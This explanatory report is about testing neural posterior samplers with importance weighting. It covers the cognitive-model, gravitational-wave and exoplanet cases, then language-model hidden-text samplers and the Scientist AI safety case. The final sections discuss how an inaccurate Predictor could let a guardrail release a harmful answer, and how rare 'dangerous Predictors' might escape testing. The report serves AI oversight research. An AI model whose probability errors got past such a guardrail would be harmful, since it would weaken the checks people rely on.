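The astronomers judged their networks by efficiency, whereas Kucharský and Bürkner (2025) used k-hat in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* to decide which of a network's answers could be repaired by weighting. Their data came from an experiment in which 11 people each made 400 quick decisions while the rewards shifted between favoring speed and favoring accuracy. The model assumes that a person switches between a fast guessing state and a slower, controlled one. The network infers eight parameters, such as how much evidence a person gathers before responding and how likely they are to stay in each state.

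The calibration test found no problems on 1,000 simulated datasets. Kucharský and Bürkner ran three further tests on the real participants. The first, a data test, compared the network's internal summary of each real dataset with its summaries of simulated ones. For the second, they computed weights with an existing Stan implementation of the model and calculated k-hat from them. For the third, they ran MCMC in Stan and trained a classifier to distinguish the MCMC draws from the network's unweighted draws. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier cannot tell them apart.

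| Participant | Data test | k-hat | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 3.81 | 99% |
| B | failed | 0.49 | 62% |
| C | passed | 0.46 | 56% |
| D | passed | 0.41 | 71% |
| E | passed | 0.53 | 65% |
| F | passed | 0.59 | 58% |
| G | failed | 1.61 | 98% |
| H | passed | 0.67 | 55% |
| I | passed | 0.32 | 55% |
| J | passed | 0.66 | 56% |
| K | failed | 0.76 | 82% |

The three participants with a k-hat above 0.7 are also the three for whom the network was furthest from MCMC. Below 0.7, a lower k-hat does not reliably mean a smaller error. Participant D, for example, has a lower k-hat than H but much less accurate raw draws. This is expected, because k-hat measures whether weighting can correct the draws rather than how much correction they need.

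For participant A, the posterior from MCMC lies in the tails of the prior for two parameters of the guessing state. The network's training data included few such cases, and it greatly underestimated both parameters. Yet its estimates of when A was guessing and when A was in control were nearly identical to those from MCMC, because the two states are easy to tell apart. Some estimates can be accurate even when the check on the full posterior fails, but the MCMC run was needed to identify them.

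### The staged procedure

Kucharský and Bürkner followed the routine that Li and colleagues had proposed in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*. It has three stages, and most datasets should need only the first:

1. Compare the dataset with the training simulations. If it looks typical, accept the network's draws as they are.
2. Otherwise, compute and smooth the importance weights. If k-hat is below its threshold, use the weighted draws.
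3. Otherwise, run MCMC.

Applied strictly to the 11 participants, the routine accepts seven sets of draws, reweights one (B) and sends three to MCMC (A, G and K). K is borderline, and Kucharský and Bürkner expect weighting to work there with enough draws. They had taken 4,000, but the sample-size formula requires about 15,000 for K's k-hat of 0.76. Even with that many, the standard error would be unreliable.

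The network took about 40 seconds to produce draws for all 11 participants, and Stan took about 15 minutes. If each Stan run takes an equal share of that time, three fallback runs add about 4 minutes. Not counting the time to compute weights, the routine then takes under 5 minutes, about a third as long as running Stan for all participants.

This calculation also leaves out training, which used 25.6 million simulated datasets. Kucharský and Bürkner report that designing the network, debugging the simulator and trying out configurations took by far the most effort. For 11 people, running MCMC on everyone would have been less work. The network is worth training when there are thousands of datasets, or when a validation step multiplies the number to be fitted. At the same speed, Stan would have needed about 23 hours for the 1,000 simulated datasets in the calibration test.

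The data test is the first stage of the routine and the weakest. Participant D passed it, so the routine would accept D's draws unweighted, even though the classifier distinguished them from MCMC draws 71% of the time. Participant B failed the test even though B's draws were better. The data test is useful when each evaluation of the joint takes a lot of compute. Otherwise, the checker should weight every dataset, which here would also have corrected D's draws and left the same three participants for MCMC.

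Each dataset needs its own test, even when a network's average error is low. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) use a network's draws as steps within an MCMC sampler, without weighting them. They prove that such a sampler can settle on an almost entirely wrong distribution even if the network's average error is arbitrarily small.

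### Why a score is low

On the same recording of GW150914 and with the same signal model, the simpler DINGO network had an efficiency of 1.48%, while the full version reached 28.8%. The full version did better because it uses a physical symmetry in the signals' arrival times. Both networks gave the same log evidence after weighting, so the weaker one's main drawback was that it needed more computation.

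The most direct test for this cause is to run a second network on the same observation. DINGO's efficiency on the merger GW190519 was 15.2% with one signal model and 0.2% with the other. The estimated log evidences differ by only about 0.1 nats, so neither model seems to describe the recording much better, and the low efficiency is probably due to the second network. BilbyFlow's result on its worst merger, GW200208_222617, also suggests a problem with the network, because DINGO reached 7.4% on it with the same signal model, although the two analyses used different priors and data settings.

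If both networks score badly, the observation itself is probably difficult. In the exoplanet study, the two networks' efficiencies had a correlation of 0.70 across the 500 spectra. Gebhard and colleagues suggest that the relevant information was hard for both networks to extract from the same spectra.

Networks also tend to be weakest where the data are most informative. Blechschmidt and colleagues tested a continuous-time flow on problems such as electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the interior of an object from electrical measurements on its surface. The network closely reproduced the posterior means and uncertainty bands from MCMC, but its accuracy fell when the posterior was very narrow or the observation was unusual under the prior. The training simulations cover the whole prior, so few of them fall near any one narrow posterior, whereas MCMC concentrates its computation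 there. Pinchbeck and colleagues saw a mild drop in efficiency for louder signals, which also have narrower posteriors, but they found that no single property of a merger explained BilbyFlow's low scores and concluded that the network needed more varied training data throughout.

An observation can be unusual in two ways, which need different remedies. One is to be possible under the model but rare in training, as participant A's data were. The model's posterior is still the right target in that case, and the checker can compute it with MCMC or ask the provider to train on a wider prior. Dax and colleagues recommend a wider prior for mergers whose chirp mass, a combination of the two black holes' masses, lies near the edge of the training range.

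By contrast, the model does not describe glitches at all, so the data or the model needs fixing first. DINGO's efficiency on the merger GW200129 was 0.1% with one signal model and 0.4% with the other. That recording contains a glitch, and the black holes' orbit may also wobble too strongly for either model. On GW200322, a possible merger, the efficiency was at most 0.1% with either model. The signal may be only a random noise fluctuation, but its chirp mass also lies near the edge of the training range, so the efficiency alone cannot identify the cause.

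DINGO has trouble fitting the phase of the wave, a nuisance variable, and one such variable can greatly lower the efficiency. Suppose a network would have an efficiency of 10% without the phase. If the other parameters confine the phase to a fiftieth of its range, but the network draws it uniformly from the whole range, the efficiency falls to 0.2%. Comparing each variable's distribution before and after weighting may not reveal this problem, because the error lies in how the phase depends on the other parameters.

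The remedy is to remove the variable from those the network infers. DINGO-IS draws a new phase from the likelihood, as described earlier. BilbyFlow leaves out three variables: the phase, the polarization angle and the time of the merger. The network infers the other 12 parameters, and the joint density in each weight is integrated over the missing three. This makes training easier, but each weight takes more computation. If the efficiency rises sharply after such a change, the nuisance variable was the main cause of the low efficiency.

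### Accept, reweight or resample

These cases support a simple rule for a single observation. The checker takes at least a few thousand draws, computes their weights, and looks at k-hat and at the effective sample size (ESS) for the question of interest:

| k-hat | ESS for the question | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Large enough | Report the weighted answer |
| Below the threshold | Too small | Take more draws |
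| Above the threshold | Any | Try a larger batch, then switch to another sampler |

It makes sense to accept unweighted draws when an answer is needed within seconds, for example to point telescopes at a possible merger, and weighting can follow later. It also makes sense when weighted and unweighted answers have agreed closely on many similar observations. In both cases the answer remains provisional until someone weights the draws.

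Pinchbeck et al. and Gebhard et al. regard an efficiency of about 1% as good. At 1%, a million weighted draws are equivalent to 10,000 exact ones. With DINGO's slower signal model, each draw takes 20 core-seconds to weight, so weighting a million takes more than 5,000 core-hours.

Before taking more draws, the checker should plot the estimated log evidence against the number of draws so far. Dax and colleagues use this plot to distinguish two kinds of low efficiency. If the network is too broad, many draws have tiny weights, but the efficiency stays roughly constant and the estimate settles, so more draws will solve the problem. If the network's tails are too thin, the estimate jumps whenever a draw with a huge weight appears, and the efficiency keeps falling, as happened with GW200129.

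Dax and colleagues suggest normalizing the weights within small batches of draws as a stopgap for thin tails, so that no draw can have more weight than one batch. The resulting bias is small only if the undersampled regions hold little probability or are scattered at random. Pareto smoothing is the better default because it comes with k-hat as a warning.

Switching to another sampler is easy for the decision experiment, where Stan needs little more than a minute per person. The weighted draws can also provide starting points for the MCMC chains. Switching is impractical for DINGO's slower signal model. Pinchbeck and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation, which is to train the network for perhaps ten more steps on the one difficult observation and then weight its new draws, but they have not yet tested it. Such training usually minimizes KL(q||p), which can be low even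 when q misses modes, so the checker should mix in some draws from the original network.

The MCMC chain that Blechschmidt and colleagues run through the network's draws is also an exact sampler in the long run. It conveniently turns weighted draws into equally weighted ones, but it cannot fix a network that has failed the check. When the weights are very uneven, the chain gets stuck on one draw and rejects nearly all others, and it can never reach a region that the network does not propose. Neither the weights nor the chain can be used for one of their test problems, a stochastic predator-prey model, because its likelihood cannot be computed.

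Even the first row of the table requires a search for missing modes on the same observation.

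## Applying the check to language models and to the Scientist AI proposal

The networks tested so far infer quantities such as masses and temperatures, and a hand-written model supplies the joint density. The explanation a network infers can also be a sentence, a chain of reasoning or a scientific theory. The check applies to a language model's hidden text because the model can compute the probability of any complete text. It does not yet apply to the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would infer theories about the world, because the published design lacks a joint density that an outsider could evaluate.

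### Sampling hidden text

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) trains samplers to fill in missing text. Suppose a story begins with X, "The cat was hungry", and ends with Y, "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". The missing sentence Z might be "She ate a mouse". A language model writes from left to right, so it can easily continue X but can't directly draw a sentence that fits both X and Y. But it can compute the probability of the whole passage, p_LM(XZY), for any proposed Z. With X and Y fixed, this is the posterior over Z without its normalizing constant. The same structure applies when X is a question, Y is its answer, and Z is the chain of thought, the reasoning that leads from one to the other.

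The sampler started as a copy of the language model. Hu and colleagues then trained it with a GFlowNet objective to produce each Z in proportion to this score. There is only one order in which to write a given string of tokens (words or parts of words), so the product of the token probabilities, including the final stop symbol, is the exact density q. The weight of a draw is

w = p_LM(Z | X) · p_LM(Y | XZ) / q(Z | X, Y)

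The first factor is the prior and the second is the likelihood. The weights average to p_LM(Y | X), the probability of the ending given the beginning, summed over everything that could come between them.

In one test with a known correct distribution, the sampler had to produce whole numbers from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Training reduced the KL divergence from 3.37 to 0.0000975 nats. If the final figure comes from the 512,000 draws that the paper plots, it is about what a perfect sampler would get from sampling noise alone.

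For the larger tasks the posterior is unknown, and Hu and colleagues judged the samplers by how useful their output was. On arithmetic problems with three numbers, for example, the trained sampler led to the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary supervised training. These scores do not measure how close q is to the posterior. The 1,024 sentences they drew for each test story would have been enough for a first estimate of the sample efficiency and k-hat.

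In the reasoning tasks, the sampler takes only the question as input. The weight includes the probability of the answer, so a checker can compute the weight only for questions with known answers.

### Long texts, paraphrases and truncation

The log weight equals log p_LM(Y | X) plus one term for each token of Z, the log ratio of the posterior's probability for that token to the sampler's. Small errors therefore add up. Suppose each term varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 0.005 nats per token. If the total is roughly normal, the efficiency falls quickly with length:

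| Tokens in Z | Standard deviation of log weight | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.005% |

The check is therefore practical for a sentence or a short argument, but much harder for pages of reasoning. Sequential Monte Carlo, which weights and resamples partial texts, can also give bounds for language models and may work better on long texts.

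Paraphrases can lower the efficiency even when the sampler gets the meaning right. Suppose the posterior divides its probability equally between "the bearing is worn" and "the bearing has worn out", and the sampler uses the first wording 90% of the time and the second 10%. The efficiency is 36%, although the sampler always names the right fault. If the checker could add up the probabilities of both wordings, in the joint and in q, the efficiency would be 100%. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) proves a related result for statistical models, that integrating out the remaining parameters reduces the variance of the weights and raises the effective sample size in large samples. With free text, nobody can list every paraphrase, so merging them requires a restricted vocabulary or a standard form for each hypothesis.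 The checker can still estimate a hypothesis's probability by adding up the normalized weights of all draws that express it, but someone has to decide which draws express it.

Truncation is more dangerous because it can leave the efficiency high. Language models often run with settings that discard improbable tokens. Suppose a sampler matches the posterior except that, at each of 100 steps, it discards tokens whose probabilities add up to 1%. It covers only 0.99^100, or 37%, of the posterior. All its weights are equal, so the efficiency is 100%, but the estimate of p_LM(Y | X) is 63% too low. The checker should turn such settings off.

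Other settings also have to match. Hu and colleagues forced the sentence to end if it reached a maximum length. The forced stop then has probability 1 in q, whatever probability the network assigned to it, and the joint should cover only texts within that length. In the arithmetic task, a calculator inserted the results of sums, so those tokens also have probability 1 in q.

Training for the story task used the score raised to a power that reached 1/0.85, which favours probable sentences. A sampler that matched this target perfectly would look flawed when checked against the original joint distribution, because a sentence a billion times less probable than another would get 39 times the other's importance weight. The provider and checker must therefore agree on the sampler's target.

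### Two-sided bounds for text

The two-sided bounds need exact posterior draws, which are easy to get for text. The checker takes a beginning X and lets the language model write a middle Z and then an ending Y, so Z is an exact draw given X and Y. Because the language model writes the endings, a small gap between the bounds doesn't guarantee that the sampler performs well on endings written by people.

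Published work has used parts of this approach. *SPG* and *DiPOD*, discussed earlier, compute upper bounds for language models, but use them for training. *Large Language Bayes* is closer to the check described here. It has a language model write programs, discards those that do not compile, and weights the rest by their estimated marginal likelihoods. If the prior is the language model's own distribution over programs, the prior factor in the joint cancels with q, and the weight is just the marginal likelihood. A checker can recompute this for any program without access to the language model. Expressing hypotheses as programs therefore avoids much of the trouble with free text, although different programs can still express the same hypothesis.

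### Theories and answers in the Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, expressed as statements about causes and effects. Its inference machine takes a question and estimates the probability of an answer, averaged over those theories. Both would be neural networks trained to approximate Bayesian probabilities.

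The target for the world model is a posterior over theories. The prior falls exponentially with a theory's length in bits, L, and the likelihood measures how well the theory explains the data D. In the simplest version, the importance weight would be

w = 2^(−L) · p(D | theory) / q(theory | D)

If one theory takes ten more bits to write than another, it must make the data 1,024 times as likely for the two theories to be equally probable. This factor depends on the language in which the theories are written, which the proposal does not specify.

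Bengio and colleagues discuss two kinds of approximation error. The network may miss a whole group of good theories, or it may find the right group but get details wrong. They suggest reducing the first error by giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, though they accept that better theories may remain undiscovered. They suggest handling the second with confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and stricter safety thresholds where the intervals are wide. They call this doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it without any new data.

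The Scientist AI proposal also argues that more computation makes the system more accurate. The correct probabilities are the training objective's only optimum, and the world model can simulate as many training examples as the computing budget allows. When answering a hard question, the system could also spend more time generating explanations to improve its first estimate. This argument concerns the limit of unlimited computation, so it can't be used to determine how far a particular network is from the posterior. The proposal acknowledges that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in specific domains.

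A theory usually describes only part of the world, so computing its likelihood means summing over everything it leaves open. Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to estimate this sum in practice. Suppose it underestimates the likelihood of one theory by a factor of 1,000. A world model trained on that estimate would give the theory a thousandth of its proper weight relative to the others. If the checker used the same estimate in the joint, the importance weights would all be equal and the check would miss the error.

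Bengio and colleagues expect errors of this kind for theories that take a lot of computation to apply. For large molecules, for example, a system with limited computation would give more weight to approximate chemical theories than to quantum mechanics. This may help prediction, but the resulting posterior depends on the network's abilities as well as on the prior and the data.

### What the safety case assumes about accuracy

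LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the Scientist AI. In July 2026 it published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The system's central component, now called the Predictor, returns the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish established facts from claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a contested claim enters the data only as a record of who said what, and the Predictor must infer its truth as a latent variable. A second network, the Explainer, proposes which latent statements to consider when answering a question.

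The case for accuracy requires a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior. It also assumes that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior's on the questions it will be asked in use. Let δ be a bound on the error after a given finite amount of training. If the Predictor's answer is inside an interval and more than δ from both ends, the posterior probability is inside that interval too. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues give no value for δ and leave corrections for finite data and computation to later work.

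The size of δ matters most for rare harms. A guardrail compares the probability of harm with and without releasing an answer, and blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm too much. Suppose that, under the posterior, releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which raises the log-odds by 2.3. A Predictor that outputs 1 in 10,000 in both cases is off by only 0.09 percentage points, but its log-odds don't rise, so the guardrail lets the answer through. The convergence assumption concerns absolute differences in probability, so even a small δ may be far too large for the guardrail.

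The main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, without assuming that the Predictor is accurate. It does assume that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with a similar training loss and that training does not strongly favour them. The theorem covers errors coordinated across many answers, not isolated mistakes from too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also says this, and describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. For readers who doubt the assumption about training, the paper offers a simpler result that holds only in the limit and requires both an accurate Predictor and a guardrail that would be safe if it used the exact posterior.

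Importance weighting could supply some of the missing evidence. For a given question, a checker could compare the Predictor's answer with a reweighted average over theories and report the difference with a standard error. That difference would directly estimate the Predictor's error on the question, if the weights passed the usual tests and no important theory was missing.

### What an outsider would need

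A trained Predictor that only answers questions is not enough. An outsider could test its calibration on questions with known outcomes, or check that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Neither test compares its answers with the posterior. For that, the developers would have to publish or give access to the following:

| Requirement | What the two papers provide |
|---|---|
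| Code for the prior over theories | A preference for short theories, but no fixed language |
| Code for the likelihood that doesn't rely on the network under test | A likelihood that the inference machine may estimate |
| The exact training data, frozen | Requirements for preparing the data, but no finished algorithm |
| A sampler of theories with a computable density | Methods that can provide one, demonstrated on short theories |
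| A way to compute the answer that each theory implies | A neural network that approximates it |

The theories must also exclude each other. In the safety case, several differently written programs for the same causal model can all be true at once, so their probabilities may add up to more than 1. The checker would need either a rule that treats equivalent programs as one theory or a joint density over the programs as written, in which each draw is exactly one program. The Predictor's answers also cannot serve directly as q because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, they will never form an exactly consistent probability distribution in practice.

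An independent likelihood is the hardest item to supply. It has to be very accurate, because its log is a sum over the whole dataset. A systematic error of 0.00001 nats per record adds up to 10 nats over a million records, enough to change the odds between two theories by a factor of 22,000. If exact calculation is impossible, the checker could use an unbiased estimate, or recalculate some likelihoods using much more compute and see whether the weights change.

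### Is the check worth demanding?

The strongest reason to demand this check is that outsiders would no longer have to take the network's accuracy on trust. Anyone who can evaluate the joint probability could repeat the test with new draws, on the question that matters, after each update to the network. As with the pump's cracked shaft, a rival scientist could expose an omission with a single theory, without understanding the network's internal workings. If that theory's joint probability were as large as the network's entire estimate of p(D), the network would be missing at least half of the posterior.

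The compute needed for the check depends on what the explanations cover. Scoring a few thousand short texts with a language model takes little compute, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. A theory about the world has to account for far more data. At one millisecond per record, scoring one theory against a billion records would take one processor about 12 days, and scoring 10,000 theories would take more than 300 processor-years. The check is more realistic for narrower questions, where most of the data are irrelevant.

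A more basic objection is that the joint may itself be learned and wrong. Hu and colleagues found that none of their pretrained models gave high probabilities to plausible stories, so they had to train one on stories before using it as the target. In the arithmetic task, a comparison model trained to maximize its score under the language model produced high-scoring nonsense that did not even use the calculator correctly. They attribute this partly to the language model's inability to tell good reasoning from bad. The GFlowNet sampler did much better on the same task, so a flawed joint need not ruin the answers. But they acknowledge that their method improves inference and does not correct errors in the language model's knowledge. A sampler could match such a joint perfectly and reproduce its errors.

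Checking for rare harms also takes many draws, as explained earlier, and a random sample of questions can likewise miss rare failures. If the Predictor is badly wrong on one question in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 random questions will include no such failure. For high-stakes decisions, the checker should therefore test the actual question before anyone acts on the answer.

Even then, a pass is statistical evidence, whereas a computer can verify a formal proof certificate step by step. The safety case includes a similar caveat about its own tests. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the assumption that they are rare, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

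These objections are good reasons not to rely on the check alone, but they don't justify withholding the joint. Without it, outsiders can't detect the errors that the check is good at finding. LawZero could start with a small problem. Five variables, for example, allow only 29,281 causal graphs without loops, few enough for a computer to score every one. If LawZero published the data, the scoring code and a trained sampler for such a problem, outsiders could compare the sampler with the exact posterior and see whether the importance weights had correctly measured the sampler's error.
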